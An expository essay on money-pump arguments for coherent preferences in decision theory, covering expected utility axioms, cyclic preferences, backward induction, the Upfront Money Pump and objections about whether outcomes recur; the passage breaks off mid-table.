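# Money-pump arguments for coherent preferences, and whether the same outcome is ever reached twice

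## Preferences, outcomes and expected utility

Money-pump arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how people and other agents should choose, given what they want and believe. They aim to show that certain patterns of preference are irrational, because someone with those preferences would, in some possible series of offers, pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they knew the whole series in advance. The philosopher Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey, and dates the name to 1965. Gustafsson uses such arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. Some critics reply that the trades never return anyone to the outcome they started with, because a thing regained after trading differs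 from the thing first held.

One of Gustafsson's examples concerns coffee. A drinker can have a cup with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and when two cups taste alike to her she prefers the one with less sugar, to keep her intake down. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and there her sweet tooth decides: she prefers three. Call the cups A (one lump), B (two) and C (three), and write X ≻ Y for "X is strictly preferred to Y". Then

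A ≻ B, B ≻ C, and C ≻ A.

Her three preferences are cyclic. Each has a sensible reason behind it, so any problem lies in how they fit together.

### What the drinker ranks

In decision theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a coin toss between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with three. A sure prospect has only one possible outcome, such as coffee with one lump for certain. The notation XpY stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise.

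How much detail an outcome's description needs depends on what the agent cares about. If a coffee drinker cares only about sugar and taste, the description leaves out the colour of the cup. But if she prefers blue cups to white ones, "coffee with one lump" is not specific enough to be an outcome, because it covers two possibilities that she ranks differently.

The basic relation is X ≿ Y, "X is at least as preferred as Y". Three others follow from it:

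- strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y, but not Y ≿ X
- indifference, X ~ Y: both X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X
- preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X

Indifference and a gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Gustafsson separates them using a souring. A souring of X, written X−, is a prospect just like X except that it is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about, usually money. (A sweetening is the reverse.) If one of two cups of coffee becomes a cent more expensive, someone who was indifferent between them will choose the other. But someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, because their qualities are too different to compare, may still be unable to rank them after a small souring, such as adding a cent to the price of the apple. Without some such difference in behaviour, it would hardly matter in practice which of the two relations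 an agent had.

Sourings also make it possible to charge someone for getting what they prefer. If the drinker prefers one lump to two, she presumably does so by some margin, so there should be a charge small enough that she would still rather pay it and have the one-lump cup than have the two-lump cup without paying: A ≻ A− ≻ B. For a person who does not care about money, the souring must be a loss of something else they value.

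### The four axioms

Expected utility theory rests on four conditions, or axioms. They come in several versions; these are the ones Gustafsson uses.

Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects.

X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X

How plausible completeness is depends partly on what a preference is. Some economists identify preference with what a person chooses or is disposed to choose. Completeness then follows automatically, since a person facing two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may lack such a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that a rational person must have a ranking of these. Gustafsson takes a preference to be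 a disposition to rank two things in a certain way if one were to compare them, so a person can have complete preferences without storing every ranking, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they consider X at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, they also consider X at least as good as Z.

If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z

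The coffee drinker breaks this axiom because she strictly prefers C to A, even though she holds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C. An agent can also break it with only one strict preference. Suppose another drinker, who cares only about taste, is indifferent between one lump (A) and two (B), and between two and three (C), but prefers three to one. His preferences are then A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A.

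Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two prospects leaves a strict preference between them as it was.

If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every p between 0 and 1

Someone who prefers a cup with one lump of sugar to a cup with two should also prefer a coin toss between the one-lump cup and a cup of tea to a coin toss between the two-lump cup and tea. Both gambles give her the same tea if the coin lands one way, and if it lands the other way, the first gives her the cup she prefers. This principle seems hard to deny in the abstract, but many people make choices about money that conflict with it.

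Continuity: no prospect is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1

A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, violates continuity if they would refuse even the tiniest risk of death for the chance of a second bar. Many people think they feel this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory argues that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, and so accept a very small risk of death for a modest gain.

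### What the theorem gives

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in 1944. If an agent's preferences over prospects meet all four axioms, there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o)

Here p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and each sum runs over all possible outcomes. Each sum is an expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Conversely, an agent who ranks prospects by expected utility meets the axioms.

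Which option has the highest expected utility can depend on more than how the outcomes are ranked. Briggs's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose walking dry and unencumbered has utility 10, walking dry with the umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

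The extra information comes from preferences over lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 0.75. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. The zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as on a thermometer, and the person's preferences then determine all the other values. The utility function u is therefore unique up to a positive linear transformation, which replaces u with a·u + b, where a is greater than 0.

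On this reading, utilities only describe preferences the agent already has, so an agent can maximise expected utility without calculating anything. No utility function can describe the coffee drinker's preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), and no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities.

Preferences that meet the axioms are called "coherent" here, which describes only how they fit together. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory, understood in this way, puts no limits on the content of an agent's ends and rules out only certain combinations of preferences. A person who wants ruin for himself and everyone else can therefore have coherent preferences.

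The theorem shows that coherent preferences have a utility function, but it gives no reason to have coherent preferences. One reply is that the axioms are intuitively right, though they can seem less so in cases where thoughtful people break them. Another is that the axioms are something like a logic of preference, so that a preference cycle is the same sort of fault as a contradiction among beliefs. The philosopher John Broome comes close to this when he argues that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". If Broome is right, a person who judges A better than B, B better than C and C better than A has misused the word, just as they would if they said the same with "taller". That helps only if preferring something amounts to judging it better, which the drinker could deny. A third reply is that maximising expected utility gives better results over many gambles, but it takes further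 argument to apply this to a choice that someone faces once.

Money-pump arguments are meant to work without assuming that the agent already accepts the axiom in question. They appeal to the agent's presumed objection to paying for what it could have had for free. Gustafsson thinks they succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he offers only something close to a money pump. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for independence assumes both completeness and transitivity.

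### Decision trees and backward induction

A series of offers is easiest to follow as a decision tree. Each point where the agent must choose is a choice node, and each branch from it is an option. A chance node is a point where luck determines which branch follows. Decision theorists usually draw choice nodes as squares and chance nodes as circles. Each path through the tree ends in something the agent finally has.

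Suppose the coffee drinker holds the one-lump cup and knows that she may be offered two free swaps. First she may swap one lump for three. If she does, she may then swap three lumps for two.

```
Node 1: swap A for C?
 ├─ no  → keeps A (one lump)
 └─ yes → Node 2: swap C for B?
           ├─ no  → keeps C (three lumps)
           └─ yes → gets B (two lumps)
```

If she treats each offer as the only choice she will ever make, she accepts the first because C ≻ A, and then the second because B ≻ C. She ends up with two lumps, although she prefers the one-lump cup she gave away.

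Backward induction means choosing now by first predicting what one would choose at each later point. The drinker starts at the end of the tree. At node 2 she would have three lumps and would swap them for two, so saying "yes" at node 1 leads to B, while saying "no" leads to A. She prefers A to B, so she refuses the first offer and keeps her one lump.

The drinker prefers the three-lump cup to the one she keeps, but she can't get it, even though a path in the tree leads to it. She would have to say yes at the first node and no at the second, and she foresees that she would not say no. Ulysses has the same problem with the sirens in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory. He would most like to sail past the island unbound and continue home, but he predicts that the song will make him stay, so he has himself tied to the mast. The song changes Ulysses's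 preferences, whereas the drinker's are the same at both nodes, and the cycle in them is enough to keep her from following the path.

The method assumes that the agent knows the tree in advance, trusts herself to follow her preferences later, and decides at each node by considering only what she can still reach from there. Some philosophers reject this last assumption, called separability.

### Back at the first cup

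If offered the right swaps, the drinker can go from one lump of sugar to three, then to two, then back to one, paying a little for the last swap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes someone at the end of such a round as "in the same situation as you started", apart from the lost money. This looks obvious when the outcomes are written as letters, because the decision tree starts with A and ends with A−.

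But an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, and the letters are only as good as the descriptions behind them. The decision theorist James Joyce has a rule for this, which Thoma reports: if some circumstance would make an agent strictly prefer an outcome with it to the same outcome without it, the description has left something out. Suppose, then, that the drinker minds having a one-lump cup when she could have had three lumps, and does not mind it when the alternative was two. By Joyce's rule "coffee with one lump" was never a single outcome. Write A₁ for one lump when the alternative is two, and A₂ for one lump when the alternative is three. Her preferences become

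A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂

and the circle has turned into a line.

Thoma describes two worries about splitting outcomes in this way. If anyone may do it, every preference cycle can be removed by describing the outcomes more finely, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. And if outcomes are fine-grained enough, none of them may ever occur twice, so nothing an agent does could reveal a cycle. Yet the drinker may be telling the truth about what she minds, and labelling both outcomes A would then misdescribe her. So anyone who claims that an agent is back where she started needs to explain what makes the last outcome the same as the first.

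## How cyclic preferences are exploited

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gave the first money-pump example. It considers three university posts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). A candidate might prefer A to B and B to C, because each time the better title pays only $500 less. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. Her preferences then form the same cycle as the coffee drinker's: A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A.

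Gustafsson retells the story with a corrupt dean, who charges a job candidate $20 each time she exchanges one offer for another. She starts with an offer of A and exchanges it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. She agrees to each exchange because she prefers the job she is getting. After one round she has her original offer and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same exchanges again.

It is not clear that the 1955 paper was meant to show someone paying for what she could have kept. Gustafsson suggests that it was meant to make a simpler point, that the candidate will regret any choice because whichever of the three jobs she picks, she prefers another. The philosopher Isaac Levi thinks this is the real trouble with cycles, and that it makes money pumps unnecessary. Rabinowicz disagrees in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014). He argues that a ranking of pairs need not settle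 a choice among three, and that the candidate might reasonably judge one of the jobs worth choosing when all three are available. A money pump avoids this dispute because the dean only offers her two options at a time.

### The standard pump

One payment is enough for the argument, so the first two swaps can be free. Write A− for the full professorship with $20 less in her pocket. The candidate's preferences are

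A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A

and she also prefers C to A−, since she prefers C even to A without the charge. The dean's offers form this tree:

```
Node 1: swap A for C?
 ├─ no  → keeps A
 └─ yes → Node 2: swap C for B?
           ├─ no  → keeps C
           └─ yes → Node 3: swap B for A−?
                     ├─ no  → keeps B
                     └─ yes → gets A−
```

Suppose first that she considers each offer in isolation, which decision theorists call myopic choice. She prefers C to A, so she swaps at node 1. She prefers B to C and A− to B, so she also swaps at nodes 2 and 3. She ends up with A−, although she could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

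Making a plan at the start does not protect her if she never asks whether she will stick to it. After considering every outcome in the tree, she might plan to stop at B. But at node 3, A is no longer available, so she must choose between B and A−, and she prefers A−.

She could avoid being exploited by refusing to pay for anything. Gustafsson rules that out with the premise that an agent who prefers one option to another would pay some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get the one she prefers. If an agent cares about money only in whole cents, a preference might be worth less than a cent to her. In that case the dean can ask her to accept a small chance of losing a cent instead of a certain loss, and he still risks nothing.

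A more serious problem is that if the candidate does not know which offers are coming, her loss may only show that the dean knew more than she did. Anyone can lose money to a better-informed trader. For the loss to count against her preferences, she must know the whole decision tree in advance, but then she can use backward induction.

At node 3 she would take A−. So swapping at node 2 would really get her A−, while refusing would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. At node 1, then, swapping gets her C and refusing leaves her with A. She prefers C, so she swaps once, stops, and pays nothing. (The coffee drinker refused at node 1 because she foresaw going on to B. Here the extra offer puts the candidate off going past C, which makes the first swap safe.)

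Rabinowicz showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) that lengthening this kind of pump does not help the dean. A person who uses backward induction foresees correctly where the first swap will lead, and she makes it only if she prefers that result to what she has. So she never finishes with something she ranks below her starting point, however many jobs are in the cycle or rounds the dean plans. By 2000 many philosophers had concluded that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, as Rabinowicz himself had argued in 1995.

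### Repeating the offer

In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that works on people with foresight. The standard pump stops as soon as the candidate refuses an offer. In the new one, the dean is persistent. He holds three meetings with her, and if she turns down a swap at one meeting he offers the same swap at the next. The order of the swaps is still A to C, C to B, and B to A−, so what she ends up with depends only on how many she accepts:

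| Swaps accepted | Final holding |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A− |

At the last meeting she will accept whatever the dean offers, because each swap gets her something she prefers and nothing comes after it. At the second meeting she therefore knows that she will swap once more whatever she does now. If she holds C, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. If she still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so she accepts again. At the first meeting she can foresee that she will accept both later swaps, so accepting now leads to A− and refusing leads to B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts and goes on to make all three swaps.

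One extra swap always moves her final holding one step along the cycle, to something she prefers. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with any number of options and rounds when she pays a little at every swap, provided the payments never add up to enough to reverse a preference.

The argument's weak point is how much the candidate has to trust herself. To decide what to do at the first meeting, she must predict what she would do after accepting and after refusing. If the argument is right, one of these moves is irrational, so she has to predict how she would behave after acting irrationally. Backward induction assumes that she would go straight back to choosing rationally.

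Gustafsson shows how the argument can fail without this assumption. Suppose the candidate expects that if she accepted the first swap, she would foolishly refuse the next two offers and finish with C. If she refused it, she expects she would choose sensibly and finish with B. Since she prefers B to C, accepting the first swap would be irrational. All the foolish refusals she predicts come after that mistake, so her expectations are consistent with her being perfectly rational as long as she has made no mistake. To reject these expectations, one would have to insist that she keep trusting herself even after a mistake.

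Rabinowicz replied in 2000 that in a short series the agent could attribute an earlier lapse to an isolated slip. That may be true of many people, but a money-pump argument is meant to apply to anyone with cyclic preferences who is otherwise rational, and a rational person could take one serious mistake as a warning of others.

### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, get round the problem by reversing the order of the offers. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The candidate keeps A until she accepts something, and accepting any offer ends the series:

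```
Node 1: swap A for A−?
 ├─ yes → gets A−
 └─ no  → Node 2: swap A for B?
           ├─ yes → gets B
           └─ no  → Node 3: swap A for C?
                     ├─ yes → gets C
                     └─ no  → keeps A
```

In the first offer, the dean asks the candidate for $20 and gives her nothing in return. Her preferences are still A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. At node 3 she would choose C over A. Refusing B at node 2 would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay at node 1 would therefore get her B, and she prefers A− to B, so she pays the $20 to keep the job she already has. She could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers, but she foresees that she would accept the second.

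This pump needs only a weaker form of trust because every move that backward induction recommends ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that the candidate chooses rationally, and trusts herself to keep doing so, at nodes she can reach without choosing irrationally. They assume nothing about what she would do after an irrational choice. The proof is by contradiction and has two steps.

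1. Suppose she could reach all three nodes without an irrational choice. At node 3 she would take C. At node 2 she would foresee this, so refusing B would mean getting C, which she likes less. Refusing at node 2 would therefore be irrational. But she can only get to node 3 by refusing at node 2, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose instead that she could reach node 2 without an irrational choice. By the first step, she could not then go on to node 3 without one, so refusing at node 2 would be irrational and she would take B. At node 1 she would foresee this, so refusing to pay would mean getting B, which she likes less than A−. Refusing at node 1 would therefore be irrational. But she can only get to node 2 by refusing at node 1, which is again a contradiction.

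So it is irrational for her to refuse the first offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that nothing prevents accepting it from being rational, and that accepting is plainly rational if she expects that she would take B if she refused.

The same proof does not work for the persistent dean, because accepting the first swap there leads to further choices. If accepting were irrational, the candidate could not count on choosing well afterwards, and so could not be sure of getting A−. In the Upfront Money Pump, accepting gives her A− at once.

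The dean can also ask for much more than $20. Suppose that, however much the candidate is already paying, she would still prefer each preferred job if it cost one cent more. The dean can then add offers to the front of the series, going round the cycle and raising the price by a cent each time. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on. At each node she would rather pay one more cent for the job she prefers than wait for the next offer. With about a hundred million such offers, the dean can open by asking for $1,000,000.02 to leave her with A, and she pays. Gustafsson thinks the amount doesn't matter to the argument, since paying anything for what she could have kept is a sign that something is wrong. The pump also works on longer cycles. The dean first offers to leave her as she is for a fee, and then offers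 each of the other options in turn.

A different design avoids backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and receives three offers. She can trade a unit of A for a unit of C, a unit of C for a unit of B, and a unit of B plus a small payment for a unit of A. If she accepts all three, she ends up with the same goods and less money, yet each trade looks like an improvement to her whatever she does about the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, as cups of coffee do and professorships generally don't, and only if her preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many she has. They add that the design still works only if her current choice doesn't affect how rationally she chooses later.

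### The premises

Gustafsson lists what the argument against cycles assumes:

- **Backward induction.** The agent uses it, at least at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice.
- **Unexploitability.** If she knows the whole tree, and could keep X by walking away from every offer, it is irrational for her to follow a plan that leaves her with a soured X instead.
- **Margins.** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers some souring of X to Y.
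- **Separability.** Only what she can still reach matters to what she should choose, which defenders of resolute choice deny.
- **Possibility.** Someone could actually face the series of offers.
- **No rational luck.** If certain preferences would force a person to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The premise about luck answers the common complaint that hardly anyone will ever meet such a dean. If a person's rationality cannot depend on whom she happens to meet, the rarity of such deans is irrelevant. For the same reason, the argument is not a prediction that people with cyclic preferences will probably lose money, or that giving up the cycle would make them better off. The candidate could change her preferences when she sees what the dean is doing, but if she has to drop the cycle to avoid paying, that supports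 the case against it.

The possibility premise is more disputable than it looks, because someone who thinks A− is a different outcome when A was available will deny that her stated preferences commit her to paying.

Levi denies that the candidate could have kept A. In his view, a person at the start of a series of offers can predict her later choices but not control them, so refusing every offer is not an option for her at node 1. Her options there are A− and whatever she would later choose, and she takes the better one. Levi compares the money she loses to a tax on having such preferences, and does not think people must change their preferences whenever someone taxes them.

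Gustafsson accepts that paying at node 1 is sensible for someone with the candidate's preferences, and criticizes the preferences themselves. Nobody has withdrawn the other offers or coerced her, and only the cycle in her preferences stops her from refusing three times. He also stipulates that she could intentionally follow any plan in the tree. This seems right, but it means that the argument depends on a generous sense of "could have kept", because she could keep A only by turning down, at node 3, something she prefers.

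Rabinowicz draws a more limited conclusion. Suppose the candidate could settle the whole series in one decision at the start, but instead deals with each offer as it comes. She pays because she decides piecemeal, since she could have chosen at the start to refuse every offer. Someone who made all her decisions together would never choose A− when A was also available, whether or not her preferences were cyclic. On this view, money pumps support the conditional advice that anyone who will make decisions one at a time had better not have cyclic preferences. This advice applies to almost everyone, because it is hard to bind oneself in advance to a long series of choices, but it is weaker than the claim that cyclic preferences are irrational as such.

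In his earlier paper, Rabinowicz also doubted that being open to exploitation proves irrationality. He thinks attitudes should be judged by the reasons for them as well as by their effects, and that there may be good reasons for a cycle. One of his examples is a fine lawn that people can use as a shortcut. Each crossing saves someone time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems better. But many crossings spoil the lawn, and the time saved does not make up for that, so no crossings at all seems better than that many.

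He supports the general point with a case about belief. A woman expects to be brainwashed into doubting something for which she has good evidence. She can reasonably ignore that future doubt when deciding how confident to be now. Yet a bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money overall by offering her bets before and after the brainwashing, each of which looks fair to her at the time. If being exploitable proved that a person was irrational, it would be irrational for her to distrust her brainwashed self.

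The comparison is imperfect because the woman's beliefs change between the bets, while the candidate's preferences are the same at every node. The woman loses because her earlier and later selves disagree about the evidence. Gustafsson emphasizes this difference, since we would expect the stages of a person to be able to coordinate when they all have the same preferences and know what the earlier stages did. The brainwashing case still counts against a blanket rule that anyone who can be made to lose for certain must be irrational, so a defender of money pumps has to explain why cyclic preferences are different. The fact that they stay constant is a good start on an explanation, but it does not show that the reasons behind the lawn-crosser's preferences are bad.

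### Avoiding the bad ending

If the candidate could pick from A, A−, B and C all at once, she would not pick A−, since A is the same job without the charge. Arif Ahmed uses this to defend cyclic preferences, in an approach he calls self-regulation. According to Gustafsson's account of Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), a self-regulating agent avoids, where she can, any option that might lead through permitted choices to something she would not have chosen from the full list. In the Upfront Money Pump, she refuses to pay at node 1. She may well end up with B, but she has not paid the dean.

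Gustafsson's first answer is that the proof by contradiction still applies to her. It shows that refusing at node 1 is irrational for anyone with these preferences, and adopting a policy of refusing does not change that. Ahmed replies that she has escaped exploitation, whether or not she is rational. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because the question is whether her preferences are rational. But if she never pays, the case against her depends on the reasoning about what she ought to do at each node, and no longer on the loss that was supposed to make the argument vivid.

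An earlier pump, by the philosopher John Cantwell, seems to make the candidate pay whatever she does. She first chooses which of three pairs to face: A− or B, B− or C, C− or A. In each pair she prefers the job with the fee, though another pair offered the same job without it. But she may start with A and finish with C−, which she prefers to A. She has then paid for a job she did not already have, and the dean has had to give up that job. Gustafsson agrees with Ahmed that this does not work as a way to exploit her.

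Gustafsson's own pump for self-regulating agents uses lotteries. The candidate starts with a ticket, G, that gives her a one-in-three chance of each of the three jobs. One minus sign marks a fee, and two mark a larger fee. All the fees are small enough that her preferences remain cyclic.

| Ticket | Draw 1 (1/3) | Draw 2 (1/3) | Draw 3 (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| G− | A− | B− | C− |
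| H | C−− | A−− | B−− |

Before the draw, the dean offers to exchange G for G−, the same ticket with a fee attached. If she refuses, the draw takes place, and he then offers her a swap at the larger fee: C if she has drawn A, A if she has drawn B, and B if she has drawn C. She prefers each swap to keeping the job she drew, so she would accept any of them. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing H, which gives her the same chances of the same three jobs as G− but at a larger fee, so she prefers G−.

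Self-regulation cannot help her here, because she will end up with either G− or H, and she would have chosen neither from a list that included G. She takes G− and pays for a ticket she could have kept for nothing. Because accepting either of the dean's offers ends the series, the pump requires no more trust in her future rationality than the Upfront Money Pump does. It does require one further premise, that she prefers a lottery to another with the same chances of the same things at a higher price. Anyone who minds paying at all would find this premise hard to reject.

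### Infinitely many offers

Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much. Suppose an agent has A, and an exploiter offers her A with one dollar, then A with two dollars, and so on without end. She can stop at any time by refusing the next offer, and keep what she has gained. But if she accepts every offer, she has to give all the money back and pay a fee, which leaves her with A−, a worse outcome than A. If she prefers more money to less, one more dollar always looks better than stopping, so it seems that she should accept every offer. If exploitability shows that preferences are irrational, it would then be irrational to prefer more money to less.

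Gustafsson replies that rationality cannot require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, she would foresee at the first node that she would accept all the later offers. Accepting the first offer would then lead to A−, while refusing it would leave her with A. She ought therefore to refuse it, which contradicts the requirement to accept every offer. To show that accepting every offer is not even permitted, he adds the precaution that an agent should not choose an option if it could lead, through permitted choices, to something worse than anything the alternative could lead to.

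It is harder to say what she should do instead. A policy of ending any such series at the first opportunity would be a mistake, because the exploiter could begin by offering to go away for a small fee, with a larger fee for accepting everything, and the policy would have her pay the small one. Gustafsson suggests, in what he calls a sketch, that she should pay nothing, accept nothing and keep A. If she planned to stop after a thousand dollars, or any other sum, she would find nothing special about that sum when she reached it and would want to go on. The advice is odd, since it has her turn down a dollar she could take and keep, but it does keep her from paying for what she already had.

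This answer works only if paying for what one could have kept is a different kind of failure from missing out on a gain, since in the infinite series the agent misses out on a gain whatever she does. The distinction matters for a set-up that Rabinowicz devised before the Upfront Money Pump. In it, an agent with cyclic preferences who uses backward induction refuses a series of swaps that would have brought her back to A with extra money. In 2014 he suggested that forgoing a sure benefit might be just as bad as accepting a sure loss. If it always were, the infinite series would show that people with ordinary preferences are irrational. One cannot reply to the Upfront Money Pump that the agent only misses out on a gain, because she actually hands over money.

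### From cycles to transitivity

The coffee drinker who cares only about taste violates transitivity without a cycle of strict preferences. If A, B and C are coffees with one, two and three lumps of sugar, his preferences are A ~ B, B ~ C and C ≻ A. The Upfront Money Pump does not work on him as it stands, because it needs three strict preferences and he has only one.

Gustafsson supplies the other two by adding small costs. Suppose the drinker also cares about money, and would pay at least two cents to have three lumps instead of one. Let the cup with one lump be free, the cup with two cost one cent (B−) and the cup with three cost two cents (C−). He prefers A to B−, because they taste the same to him and A is cheaper. He prefers B− to C− for the same reason. And he prefers C− to A, because he can taste the difference and thinks it worth two cents. So

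A ≻ B− ≻ C− ≻ A

and the pump works on these three options. The same method turns A ≻ B ≻ C ~ A into a cycle.

The method assumes that anyone indifferent between X and Y prefers X to a soured Y. This is a limited form of transitivity, so someone who doubts transitivity may doubt it too. A traveller might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remain indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson responds that indifference which persists after one option is soured behaves like a preferential gap, and that a variant of his money pump for such gaps would exploit the traveller.

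He also offers a route that does not use sourings. Suppose someone draws one of three cards, not all equally likely, and the card determines which cup the drinker gets:

| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | C | A | B |
| Gamble 2 | A | B | C |
| Gamble 3 | B | C | A |

On card 1, the drinker prefers what gamble 1 gives him to what gamble 2 gives him, and on the other two cards he is indifferent, so it seems that he should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, he should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 because of card 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1 because of card 2. These preferences form a cycle, so the Upfront Money Pump applies to them.

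This route relies on the dominance principle that one should prefer a gamble that is at least as good as another whatever happens, and better in some case with nonzero probability. The traveller's indifference is not a counterexample to that principle, so relying on it does not assume what he disputes. But the principle is close to independence, and Gustafsson later uses transitivity to argue for independence, so a critic could call that later argument circular. Gustafsson thinks the method with small costs is better in this respect. Both arguments need completeness to deal with the case in which a person considers A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, but has no ranking of A and C.

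## Which outcomes must be the same for the trades to work

The dean's offers cost the candidate money only if two assumptions hold. The return assumption is that she ends with what she had at the start, minus some money. The stability assumption is that her ranking of the jobs does not depend on what she has already refused or what else is on offer. A critic can reject either assumption and accept the other.

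The table shows where each assumption is used in the standard pump, with a candidate who considers each offer in isolation, and in the Upfront Money Pump, with a candidate who uses backward induction.

| Step | What the step relies on | Other jobs in the picture | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, node 1 | C over A | B and A− may follow | stability |
| Standard, node 2 | B over C | she has given up A | stability |
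| Standard, node 3 | A− over B | she has given up A and C | stability |
| Standard, result | A− is A minus $20 | three swaps lie between them | return |
| Upfront, node 3 | C over A | she has refused A− and B | stability |
| Upfront, node 2 | B over C | she has refused A− and still holds A | stability |
| Upfront, node 1 | A− over B | she still holds A | stability |
| Upfront, result | A− is A minus $20 | she never let go of A | return |

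In the standard pump, the candidate trades away the full professorship and gets it back two swaps later. A critic could say that the job has changed by then. Perhaps her future colleagues heard about the haggling and think less of her, so the job is now worse in ways beyond the missing $20. That objection has little force against the Upfront Money Pump, where she keeps the same contract throughout and pays for it, so there is no regained job to compare with the original.

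The stability assumption matters just as much in both pumps. The candidate's preferences are between pairs of jobs, so she prefers C to A when she is comparing those two. The Upfront Money Pump applies that preference at node 3, after she has turned down two other offers, and applies her preference for A− over B at node 1, while she still holds A. If either preference reverses in those circumstances, the reasoning that leads her to pay fails.

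### Minding what one could have kept

Frederic Schick made this objection in 1986. As Gustafsson reports it, the candidate may prefer A− to B and still prefer B to the more specific outcome of getting A− when she could have kept A. Anand (1993), in *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference*, argues that rationality does not require transitive preferences, and makes much the same point using counterfactuals. If "she prefers A− to B" describes her choice when those are the only two options, it does not settle what she would choose when she already has A.

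Suppose this is the only change to her preferences. At node 3 she would still take C, so at node 2 she would still take B. At node 1 she therefore compares paying $20 to keep A with ending up with B. Because she could have kept A for free, she now prefers B, so she refuses to pay and then swaps A for B, and the dean gets nothing. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's proof, the step about node 3 still holds, but the step about node 2 fails because it relies on her preferring A− to B at the start.

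She does lose the full professorship, which she would have chosen over B if offered only those two. Her dislike of being pumped does not help her keep it. Gustafsson points out that once she has refused the first offer, she can no longer be made to pay for A, so the dislike gives her no reason to choose differently at nodes 2 and 3.

The dislike also has to be strong enough to make her refuse the trade. Suppose she would pay up to $300 to have A instead of B if those were her only options. After the dean's $20 charge, A is still worth $280 more to her than B. If avoiding the annoyance of paying for what she could have kept is worth $50 to her, she will still pay the dean. She would refuse only if avoiding it were worth more than $280. So the stability assumption allows her to care about what she has passed up, as long as her feelings about it are too weak to reverse a preference.

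The dean can respond by lowering his price to a cent. That works if she dislikes wasting money, since her annoyance shrinks with the price. But if she dislikes being made a fool of, paying a cent may bother her as much as paying $20, and then no discount will persuade her to trade.

### A candidate who refuses everything

A candidate with a different concern can keep both A and her money. For example, she might enjoy turning down a corrupt dean and rank the four endings of the Upfront Money Pump by how many of his offers she refused.

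| Ending | Her answers | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| A, kept to the end | no, no, no | 3 |
| C | no, no, yes | 2 |
| B | no, yes | 1 |
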